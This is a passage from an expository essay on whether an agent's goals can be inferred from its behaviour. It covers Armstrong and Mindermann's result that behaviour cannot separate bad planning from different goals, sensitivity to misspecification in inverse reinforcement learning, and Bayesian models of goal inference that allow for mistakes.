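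The two-step planner falls between these extremes. If its machine can't search further than two steps, it is planning as well as it can, and its left turn doesn't show which prize it prefers. If the machine could search four steps but the program stops at two, turning left is bad planning if the agent values the right-hand prize more. Its path is the same in both cases. Even an engineer might be unsure whether the limit belongs to the machine or the program, for example if the search depth is a setting that nobody has ever changed. Lieder and Griffiths treat people's limits as fixed when they work out the best strategy, but note that development or exhaustion can change those limits enough to require a new analysis.

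*Goal-directedness* suggests explaining an agent's behaviour by a goal and a set of limits, such as the number of positions a chess program can examine per move, and preferring simpler explanations. An explanation that uses a single search depth is then better than one that adds a separate exception for each mistake. This preference is sensible, but some agents really do have complicated limits, and an observer who relied on it would misjudge them.

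### No free lunch in search

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, can look like a proof that there is no such thing as good planning. They concern algorithms that look for a high value by trying one point after another and seeing what each is worth. For any two algorithms a and b that never try the same point twice:

Σ P(values | f, m, a) = Σ P(values | f, m, b)

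The sums run over every function f, that is, every possible assignment of values to points. Here m is the number of points tried, and "values" is any particular sequence of results. Every algorithm, including random search, therefore does equally well on average over all functions, weighted equally.

Suppose a town has three bakeries, each either open or shut, which gives eight possible combinations. A robot that doesn't know which are open has time to visit two. It will find at least one open in six of the eight combinations, whichever order it uses, and even if it chooses the second bakery based on what it found at the first. No search strategy is better than another unless some combinations are more probable than others.

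This supports the point that a standard of good planning needs a set of environments. But the equal average is over every possible arrangement, most of which have no pattern that a searcher could use. Real towns do have patterns. For example, bakeries on the same street may shut on the same day, and a robot that learns this from one locked door will outperform one that doesn't. Later work showed that the result holds for a limited set of functions only if shuffling a function's values among its points never produces a function outside the set, and few realistic sets of problems have that property.

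The theorems also count only how many points an algorithm tries, so they don't rank a fast program against a slow one that tries the same points. They don't apply to a robot that already has a reliable list of opening hours, because it doesn't have to discover the values by visiting. For such a robot, some routes are better than others. The theorems also compare ways of pursuing a given objective, whereas an observer inferring a goal knows the behaviour but not the objective. They give no reason to think that every goal fits every behaviour.

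### A standard for a task and a class of agents

An observer can still define good planning relative to a set of environments, a class of machines and a penalty for computation, and then test each candidate goal by comparing the agent's behaviour with what the best programs for those machines would do in pursuit of that goal. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes it as a strength of resource rationality that modellers must state the agent's resources. Two observers who disagree about a robot's goal can then check whether they have assumed different machines.

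For many purposes this is enough, particularly if the observer chooses situations in which all the plausible standards agree. If both prizes are within two steps of the junction, the robot will turn towards the one it values more, whether it can see two steps ahead or two hundred. Its choice in this easy test is therefore better evidence of its goal than its choice in a harder one.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play games of up to five rounds, in which a player could gain at the expense of a partner or the environment. They inferred each model's preferences together with parameters for how it made choices, such as the probability that it considered only the current round. This predicted new choices better than inferring preferences while assuming that the models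 planned and chose almost perfectly. But a small contribution to a shared fund could still come from indifference to the partner or from a failure to look ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate the two explanations.

In the last round, however, there are no later rounds to plan for. The language models still earned more for themselves than their choices in separate one-off tasks had predicted. Short-sightedness can't explain that difference, though the two kinds of task may have differed in other ways that affected the choices.

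Tests that take only two steps of planning can't cover every goal, because some goals, such as founding a city, take a long plan to pursue. For these goals, an observer has to assume how far ahead the agent can plan, and a different assumption may lead the observer to infer a different goal.

A relative standard is also less satisfying as a definition of a goal. On Dennett's view, we can choose whichever class of machines gives the best predictions and accept that another class might do about as well. But anyone who thinks the robot at the junction definitely prefers one prize needs a fact about the robot that settles which of its limits to hold fixed. An engineer could look up the search depth in the code of a hand-written route-finder. A trained network usually contains no such number, so observers have to estimate its skill from the same behaviour that is supposed to reveal its goal.

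## Why behaviour cannot separate bad planning from a different goal

Researchers could infer both an agent's search depth and its goal because they had assumed beforehand what kind of planner it was. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that without such an assumption, an observer can't rule out any goal from the agent's behaviour, even if they know everything the agent would ever do. They also argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, though they prove only part of that argument.

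### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the agent's surroundings as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. In their version, a policy π picks one action in every state, a reward function R gives numbers from −1 to 1, and a planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if

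p(R) = π

The observer knows the agent's surroundings and its whole policy, so they can already predict every action. They still have to split the policy into a planner and a reward function, and watching the agent longer can't help with that.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

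Suppose the delivery robot always turns left at one junction and right at the next. If each possible turn is worth either 0 or 1 to it, there are 16 possible reward functions and four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners assign it the robot's policy. If all planners are equally probable, watching the robot doesn't change the probability of any reward function.

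An observer can do better only by treating some planners as more probable than others. The probability of the behaviour given a goal is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and we can't get P(p), the probability of each planner, from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The path the robot took is a fact about what is, while its reward function determines which path it ought to have taken.

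### Three degenerate pairs and a reversed one

Suppose left leads to the bakery at both junctions. A sensible reading of the robot's behaviour might be that it wants to deliver flour but has a fault that makes it choose the worse turn at the second. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs of planner and reward, which they call degenerate, that reproduce any policy without explaining it. The table gives the reward for each turn under these three pairs, the sensible pair and its reverse.

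| Pair | First junction: left, right | Second junction: left, right | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Left, then right, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | The highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | The lowest immediate reward |
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | The highest at the first junction, the lowest at the second |
| Reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | The lowest at the first junction, the highest at the second |

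Under the indifferent pair, the robot has no goal and follows a fixed sequence of turns. Under the greedy pair, its goal is to make exactly the turns it does make, so it never errs. The anti-greedy pair makes every turn an error, because the robot's goal is to avoid those turns. All five pairs produce the same behaviour, a left turn and then a right turn.

Under the greedy pair, the agent is perfectly rational and meant everything it did. A commenter on the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a drunken guest who knocks over a friend's dresser, which on this reading the guest planned to do.

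Any pair can be reversed. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then

−p(−R) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel, so the policy stays the same. Reversing the sensible pair gives a robot that wants to avoid the bakery, and that chooses wrongly at the first junction and correctly at the second. Both readings contain one mistake, but at different junctions.

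### The cost of acting on a wrong goal

Suppose a helper takes over the robot's steering and tries to do what the robot wants. Its regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy would have earned, measured by the robot's true reward function:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the helper's policy, V(π, R) is the total reward it can expect, and V*(R) is the most that any policy can expect. For every policy π,

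max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. So whatever the helper does, its regret under some goal compatible with the robot's behaviour is at least half the largest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for agents that receive false reward signals. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Under the reward function that puts the best and worst policies furthest apart, the best policy earns M and the worst earns m. If the helper's policy earns G, its regret is M − G. Under the opposite reward function, the same policy earns −G and the best policy earns −m, so the regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the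 largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

Suppose each turn at the two junctions is worth 1 or −1. Totals then run from −2 to 2, and the largest possible regret is 4. A helper that turns left at both has no regret if the robot wants to reach the bakery, but a regret of 4 if it wants to stay away. A helper that tosses a coin at each junction has an expected regret of 2 whatever the robot wants. By the bound, no policy can guarantee an expected regret below 2. So a helper that knows everything the robot would do, but assumes nothing about its planner, can't guarantee to serve it better than by tossing coins.

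Everitt and colleagues illustrate their version with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot could ignore that reading and bake cakes instead, but if any reading may be false, the reading it gets for baking cakes may be the false one. In a related result, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that when there are two states and the goal may be to occupy either one, no policy does better in the worst case than hedging by alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

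The bound applies to the worst case and does not measure how probable that case is. A helper with good reason to think that robots usually want to reach bakeries can expect to do much better than a coin flip, but that reason has to come from something other than the robot's behaviour.

A helper may also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative adverts, then infers from their purchases that they really like the product. The adverts may have given people a new desire, which they then pursued rationally, or disrupted their planning so that they bought something they never wanted. The full policy, which includes what people do after seeing an advert, is the same in both cases.

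### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. An observer could choose between planner-reward pairs in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. In the usual Bayesian version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability.

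Anyone who has a compatible pair can turn it into a degenerate one. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. For the indifferent pair, the next step is to wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and to add a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The instructions for doing this are short and don't depend on how complicated the policy is. If they take at most c bits, then for every compatible pair (p, R),

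K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds even for the simplest compatible pair, so no compatible pair can be more than c bits simpler than the indifferent pair. The same reasoning applies to the greedy, anti-greedy and reversed pairs. Reversing a pair twice restores it, so the complexities of the original and reversed pairs differ by at most c bits.

These results are proved for any programming language in which the instructions take at most c bits. The claim that c is small for ordinary programming languages is semi-formal. It is plausible because most languages can express a minus sign, or a search for the largest number in a list, in about a line, but nobody has defined which languages are reasonable or how small c has to be.

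Both the degenerate pairs and the sensible pair could be among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair isn't. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the strength of this effect for each product and each person. People also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about a decision problem after hearing an argument. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to a sensible pair, although philosophers and economists have long looked for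 one.

These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. The comparison depends on whether the policy has a shorter description that doesn't go through the sensible pair. If people's behaviour comes from something like desires and a flawed way of pursuing them, describing those may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The shortest program for the indifferent pair would then contain the sensible pair, plus a few instructions for converting it into the indifferent one. Specifying every bias adds length only if those details don't follow from the shortest description of the policy, and nobody has proved that they don't.

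The size of c also matters more than "about as simple" suggests. If the sensible pair is 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, its prior probability is about a million times higher. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, worried that the constant in an earlier version could have been large enough to make the result unimpressive. The reviewer still considered the simplicity argument the paper's main contribution, because the regret theorem was close to the one Everitt and colleagues had already proved.

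The reversed pair is harder to dismiss this way. We can reverse a description of the robot by replacing "highest" with "lowest" and changing the sign of each reward, which may not make the description any longer. In the table, the sensible and reversed rows are almost equally long. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest, a preference for simplicity might give the reversed pair nearly the same probability.

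A critic could object that this argument proves too much, because physical theories can also be divided in degenerate ways. A theory could start with an empty universe and have a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes another, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish such a theory from the ordinary one it copies, but the choice between them doesn't affect prediction. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but a helper would act differently depending on which one they accepted. In the comments, one reader considers somebody who drinks coffee every morning and never tries heroin. Perhaps this person would rather not drink coffee and does so out of weakness, in which case a helper would withhold it. Or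 perhaps the person would want heroin and avoids it by mistake, in which case a helper would supply it.

### Ambiguities that more evidence can settle

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Researchers have known since the field began that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Most earlier work assumes that the agent plans perfectly, and under that assumption the remaining ambiguity is either harmless or removable.

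Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the harmless kind of unidentifiability representational. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change what an agent should do in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore represent the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward function that gives everything the same value also fits any behaviour, because an agent that doesn't care what happens can't choose badly. Amin and Singh accept that no experiment can exclude this possibility, and require their method to work only for agents that care about something.

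Experimental ambiguity can be removed by observing the robot in other environments. If the robot passes a launderette on its way to the bakery, it may want to pass the launderette or to reach the bakery. Moving it to a town where the two lie in opposite directions would show which it wants. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose how actions lead from one state to another needs only a small number of environments to find the reward function, apart from its units.

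Moving rewards along a route can also leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose the robot values a reward one step later at 0.9 of its full amount. If we pay it 9 points for entering a yard and charge it 10 for leaving on the next step, the trip is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 more than before, so the robot has no reason to behave differently. In general, we can give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

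R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this example. The yard has a potential of 10 and every other place has 0. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is the only ambiguity left in the rewards if the agent follows a standard form of noisy rationality and the observer knows the discount factor and how the surroundings work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that without that knowledge, behaviour can't determine an agent's rewards, its beliefs about what follows each action, and its discount factor all at once, unless the observer adds restrictions.

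Armstrong and Mindermann add a different kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing how well the agent plans. Changing the units doesn't remove it, because the sensible and reversed pairs give the robot opposite goals. Observing the robot in more environments doesn't necessarily remove it either. Taking the robot to a new town adds rows to the table of what it does, but the theorem still applies to the longer table. Asking the robot what it wants also adds rows, because its answer is more behaviour, and a planner can produce true answers, false answers or meaningless noises.

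### Attempts to escape the result

The simplicity argument depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that it fails in some languages. A language could use the single character "0" for the sensible pair and very long strings for all the others. The complexity of a thing differs between two languages by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be as large as we like. An observer could choose a language in which Occam's razor favours the sensible pair, but designing it would require already knowing which pair is sensible. The assumption about the agent would then be built into the language instead of P(p).

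A different measure of simplicity could avoid the need for a special language. Counting running time as well as length might penalise the greedy pair, because the obvious way of running it works out the whole policy again for each action it compares. But the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself, and the greedy pair can be made almost as fast if the planner receives the program that computes the rewards and can detect the policy inside it. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's does not exclude the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the robot is indifferent at half of the town's junctions and greedy at the rest.

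People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. People's agreement shows that such assumptions exist and that people can use them without being able to state them. To apply the same assumptions to a delivery robot, we would have to assume that the robot goes wrong in the ways people expect. Agreement about the robot's goals wouldn't show that it does, since observers who share a wrong assumption also agree.

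#### Testing the planner on other goals

The indifferent planner is hardly a planner, because it would do the same thing whatever the goal. Shah's example of two noughts-and-crosses players suggests that we should judge a planner by what it would do under other rules. If we require a planner to respond to its reward function, we rule out the indifferent pair. The greedy and reversed pairs remain, because both their planners make the robot turn the other way at a junction if we swap the rewards for left and right.

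An observer can learn more by watching the same agent pursue a goal the observer already knows. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards, either to learn how the agent plans or to learn directly which rewards go with which behaviour. Suppose we tell the robot to go to a restaurant that lies to the right at both junctions. It will turn right and then left if the sensible account of its planner is correct, or left and then right if the reversed account is correct. We can therefore tell which account is correct, which we could never do by watching the robot on its own errands.

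But the test assumes that the robot adopts the goal we give it and plans in the same way for both goals. Suppose it ignores our goal and keeps trying to deliver flour, with the fault at the second junction. It will turn left and then right, as the reversed account predicts. If we thought it was trying to reach the restaurant, we would conclude that its planner was the reversed one, and that on its own errands it wanted to avoid the bakery. When both assumptions hold, the test provides evidence that the theorem leaves out, because a policy describes what an agent does with the goal it has, not what it would do with another.

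#### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same policy can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only four tens would beat her hand, but Bob is playing as confidently as if he had them. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her move is the same either way, but if we could read her program, we might be able to tell which she wants. The program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when the chance is high, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when the chance is low.

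This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is a chance of winning. The label is a clue in a program written by someone else, but brains and trained networks don't come with labels. In the comments on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asks whether even a complete model of a person's brain would help without a function that maps the brain's state to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

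*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose whole program is known. It presses button 0 until somebody presses a third button, X, which switches it to button 1. Pressing X again switches it back. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X makes it malfunction. It may want to press button 1, in which case X repairs it. Or it may want to press whichever button X selects. Knowing the whole program isn't enough to tell which of these is its goal.

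Examining an agent's internals helps most when the agent has separate parts for predicting outcomes and for evaluating them, as some trained systems do. The observer can then treat the evaluating part as the reward function. This assumes something about what a goal is, but it is more plausible than assuming that every planner is equally probable.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

An observer might still adopt a standard model of the planner and hope that it is close enough. Several papers examine how close it has to be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who knows the full policy but may be wrong about how it came from the reward function. If the observer assumes perfect planning, any error in that assumption can lead to a reward function that recommends different actions. Assuming noisy rationality is safer, because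 the observer can have the wrong value of the reliability parameter β and still rank all policies correctly, as long as the true value is positive. If the agent is not noisily rational but still chooses the best action more often than any other, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will at least identify the best actions.

Both models fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even small errors of this sort can produce large errors in the inferred reward, though in their first paper they had expected only small ones. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount,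 the observer can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the distance between most pairs of reward functions.

Suppose the robot can drive straight to the bakery, which is worth 1 to it, or go through the yard, which is worth nothing. It drives straight to the bakery. Its discount factor is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.89. Under that assumption, the robot's choice fits a reward function that gives −178 for entering the yard and 200 for leaving it, because the detour is worth 0.89 × 200 − 178 = 0. With the true discount factor, the same detour is worth 0.9 × 200 − 178 = 2, which is more than 1. A helper who used this reward function with the true discount factor would send the robot through the yard.

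A similar trick works when the observer is wrong about where actions lead. If the observer thinks a turn is equally likely to lead to either of two streets, rewards of 100 for the first street and −100 for the second cancel out. If the true probability of reaching the first street is 60%, the turn is worth 20 on average.

Small errors in observed behaviour can be just as misleading. With β = 1, a robot that values a left turn 0.001 more than a right turn will go left 50.025% of the time, and one with the opposite preference will go left 49.975% of the time. An observer would need millions of trips to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem remains even if we consider only reward functions above a substantial size. Large rewards that cancel out, like those for the yard, can make the whole function as large as we like while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

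These are worst cases, and few observers would seriously consider that a robot might lose 178 on entering a yard and gain 200 on leaving. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, provided the true one is still allowed. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too show that small, deliberately chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but also identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people would then lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, that a single reward function fits the data best, usually fails. They also object that the measure of error can count two reward functions as close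 even when they rank policies in opposite orders.

In simulations, assuming the wrong planner harmed goal inference more than the agent's irrationality did. *Human irrationality* compared an observer who knew what kind of irrational planner an agent had with one who always assumed noisy rationality. The gap between the two observers was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality when the observer knew the kind.

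The agent may also get better at planning while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who assumes only that the agent will eventually act well, either because its average regret shrinks towards zero or because its choices approach noisy rationality. It proves that some methods of inferring the reward function are reliable under these assumptions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

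## Assumptions about error that let goals be inferred

If behaviour alone can't distinguish bad planning from a different goal, an observer who infers a goal correctly must be relying on something else, usually an assumption about how agents make mistakes. Children make such assumptions long before they can state them.

In 1995 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys. One was a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled its ends, and another was a box with a recessed button that set off a buzzer. Ten children watched an adult perform the intended act with each toy. Another ten watched him try and fail three times with each toy. For example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell, and his stick missed the button to the left, then to the right, then too high. He gave no sign in words or expression that anything had gone wrong. A third group saw him handle the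 toys without attempting these acts, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Those who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, about as often as those who had seen it completed (38 of 50). The other two groups performed it in 10 and 12 trials. The children who had seen failures took about five seconds on average to perform the act, too quickly for much trial and error.

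The adult's misses fell on different sides of the button, as random errors would. If he had hit the same spot beside it every time, the children might have taken that spot as his target. Nine of the ten children who saw him only handle the toys copied at least one of his arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.

Strictly speaking, the children who finished the man's failed acts were wrong about his goal, because he was successfully missing on purpose. His movements were equally consistent with a skilled man trying to miss and a clumsy man trying to press the button. The children made the normative assumption that someone who repeatedly comes close to doing something is trying to do it.

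### Charity and humanity

Philosophers have tried to state such assumptions as principles for interpreting people. Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter takes a speaker to be mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards. Suppose a companion with good eyesight sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome "yawl". The companion may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, but Davidson thought it more plausible that the companion uses the word differently from the interpreter. Davidson allowed for error, but thought we could recognise it only against a background of shared belief.

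Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that charity can lead us to credit people with true beliefs they had no way of forming. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man Paul can see isn't a philosopher, and his martini glass contains water. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher who is out of sight in the garden. Taking Paul to mean the man in the garden makes his remark true, but he surely means the man he can see. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, we assume that a person's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world much as ours do, so we should expect people to make the mistakes we would make in their place.

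The principles of charity and humanity can lead us to infer different goals for the delivery robot at the locked door. Using charity, we would tend to assume that it knew the bakery was shut and had come to wait. Using humanity, we consider whether we would have known this in its place. If the baker changed the opening hours that morning, we would have made the same mistake, so the robot may well have come to deliver.

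David Lewis set out six constraints on interpreting an imaginary person, Karl, and two of them bear directly on goals. His rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. His version of charity requires Karl to believe and want roughly what we would if we had his experience and upbringing. Most of the other constraints concern Karl's language.

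Lewis's rationalisation principle excludes an agent that has no goal and one that always chooses the worst action, but it allows the greedy pair, in which the agent wants to make exactly the turns it makes. His charity principle excludes that pair, because hardly anyone in Karl's place would care about those turns for their own sake. Neither principle follows from Karl's behaviour.

### When a failed plan still reveals its goal

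Noisy rationality is also an assumption about how agents go wrong, but it works badly when one ill-considered step makes the goal impossible to reach. Suppose the bakery lies behind two gates, each of which takes one token to open. The robot has one token, and the only two others are in a yard behind a third such gate. The robot should open the yard first, but it opens the first gate to the bakery and gets stuck at the second.

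Opening that gate put the bakery out of reach, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality considers the action very unlikely if the robot's goal is the bakery. If the goal is a launderette that needs no token, opening the gate only wastes a little time. The observer therefore concludes that the robot wants the launderette, even though it is at the bakery's second gate.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume instead that the agent plans a little, acts, and plans again. At the start of each round of planning, the model draws a random budget, which limits how many situations the agent can examine. The agent then searches outwards from where it is, preferring situations that look promising:

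P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

Here f(s, g) is the cost of reaching situation s plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost to goal g, and γ sets how random the search is. This γ is not a discount factor. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out its plan as far as the last situation it examined. It plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

Suppose the robot's search stops before the second gate three times in ten, and that the robot then opens the first gate. A robot heading for the bakery therefore opens the first gate by mistake with probability 0.3. Suppose also that a robot heading for the launderette would open it with probability 0.02, and that the two goals were equally likely beforehand. Seeing the robot open the first gate then raises the probability that it was heading for the bakery from 0.5 to 0.94, so the plan is strong evidence for that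 goal even though it fails.

To apply this, the observer keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move. The observer doesn't need to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

In a pilot study, eight people watched an agent in a maze of locked doors, single-use keys and three gems, and judged which gem it wanted. The model's probabilities correlated with the participants' average judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-rationality model. The ten paths were chosen to include six with detours or failures, where the two models differ most.

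The model's advantage in accuracy is less clear. After three quarters of each path, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of the gem problems, and in 91% of problems where an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. A standard noisy-rationality method scored 33% and 56%, but it often ran out of computing time. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave this method the whole path beforehand, so that it could concentrate its computation there, it scored 80% and 96%. With that help, it was more accurate than the model after three quarters of the path in all four kinds of problem they tried, though it was less accurate in three of them after the first quarter.

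The imperfect planners in these tests also came from the model being tested, with the same settings. On paths produced by five people, the model scored 79% for the gems and 73% for the words. The model assumes that an agent always tries to get closer to its goal and fails only because it searches too little or too randomly. Its inferences would be wrong for an agent that reliably searched in the wrong direction.

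### Mistakes about goals, plans and actions

A person who steps out of the house and immediately turns back for her keys may have taken one step too many. If she reaches the bus stop before turning back, she probably failed to plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) adds two kinds of mistake to the model of limited search so that it can draw such distinctions. At each step, the agent has a small probability of performing an action it didn't plan. It also has a small probability of confusing its goal with a similar one, or of recovering from such a confusion.

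The second addition separates an agent's original goal from the one it is pursuing now. In one example, an agent stacked blocks to spell "paer", and people who saw this judged that it was trying to spell "pear". A noisy-rationality model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The new model's inference matched people's judgment because it treats a jumbled word as a confused version of the intended one.

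Alanqary and colleagues compared the models with human judgments on 16 paths in each of two puzzles, with 18 people judging the gem puzzle and 27 the word puzzle. The full model correlated best with the average human judgments in both, at 0.87 for the gem puzzle and 0.86 for the word puzzle. Simpler models that allowed only for slips of action did slightly better on gem paths with such slips. In the word puzzle, the noisy rationality model did well even when agents planned poorly, probably because they corrected their plans within a move or two.

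The word model fitted best with a 5% chance of a slip at each step when it allowed for confused goals, and with a 20% chance and a much more random search when it did not. The same misspelling can therefore be explained by a confused goal or by several clumsy moves, depending on which mistakes the observer considers possible.

People seem to infer the goal without settling this question. When the researchers asked about mistakes, participants noticed 81% of them in the gem puzzle and 70% in the word puzzle, but recognised slips of action as slips only 20% of the time.

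"Paer" counts as a mistake in this model because the observer knows that the goal is one of five English words. Someone who wanted to spell "paer", perhaps as a surname, would seem to the observer to have made a mistake. The list of candidate goals is a normative assumption too, and here the inference depends on it as much as on the model of error.

### Agents that seem erratic

An observer who has no model of an agent's mistakes might at least notice that it is making them, and become less confident. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that a widely used formula can do the opposite. It scores each goal by

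1 / (1 + exp(β × extra cost))

and then divides the scores by their sum. The extra cost is how much more the goal costs to reach given what the agent has done. In one example, an agent set off efficiently towards the first of three goals and then began driving in circles. With β at 0.1, the formula gave that goal a probability of 0.42 before the first loop, 0.47 after it and 0.48 after the second. The loops add the same cost for every goal, and as the costs grow, the 1 in the formula matters less and stops softening the differences between goals.

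To correct this, Masters and Sardina measure how rational the behaviour looks without assuming which goal the agent has. For each candidate goal, they divide the cost of the best possible route by the cost of the best route that includes what the agent has already done. The highest ratio is the rationality measure. If someone might be frying eggs, boiling potatoes or making soup, heating the oven wastes effort in all three cases, so the measure falls.

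Their formula scores each goal by exp(−β × extra cost), where β is now the rationality measure raised to a chosen power. Suppose the bakery and the restaurant would each have cost the robot 10 units to reach, but its wandering has raised the totals to 20 and 24. The measure is 10/20, or 0.5, and squaring it gives a β of 0.25. The bakery's probability is then 0.73, whereas a fixed β of 1 would give 0.98. For the agent driving in circles, the new formula lowers the first goal's probability from 0.98 to 0.58 after one loop. By the agent's tenth visit to the same spot, the probability is 0.34, close to the one-in-three chance of a random guess.

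This comes close to judging an agent's competence without knowing its goal, but the judgement depends on the list of candidate goals. If baking bread were on the list, heating the oven would count as sensible. The formula also never changes which goal ranks as most likely, because it assumes that bad planning makes behaviour less informative but never misleading. If a robot wanted to go to the restaurant but drove efficiently to the bakery because of an error in its address book, the formula would give it a perfect score for rationality and assign high probability to the wrong goal.

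### Learning the planner from data

An observer could try to learn a model of error instead of choosing one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking in a map and a reward function and producing a policy. The observer can then infer the rewards by adjusting them until the network produces the observed behaviour.

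Since no amount of data can determine both the planner and the rewards, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They first assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This still allows the observer to conclude that the agent reliably seeks the least reward under the opposite reward function. To rule that out, they tried two further assumptions. In one, the observer knows the rewards in some tasks and learns the planner from those. In the other, the observer assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The network that models the planner first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then training adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

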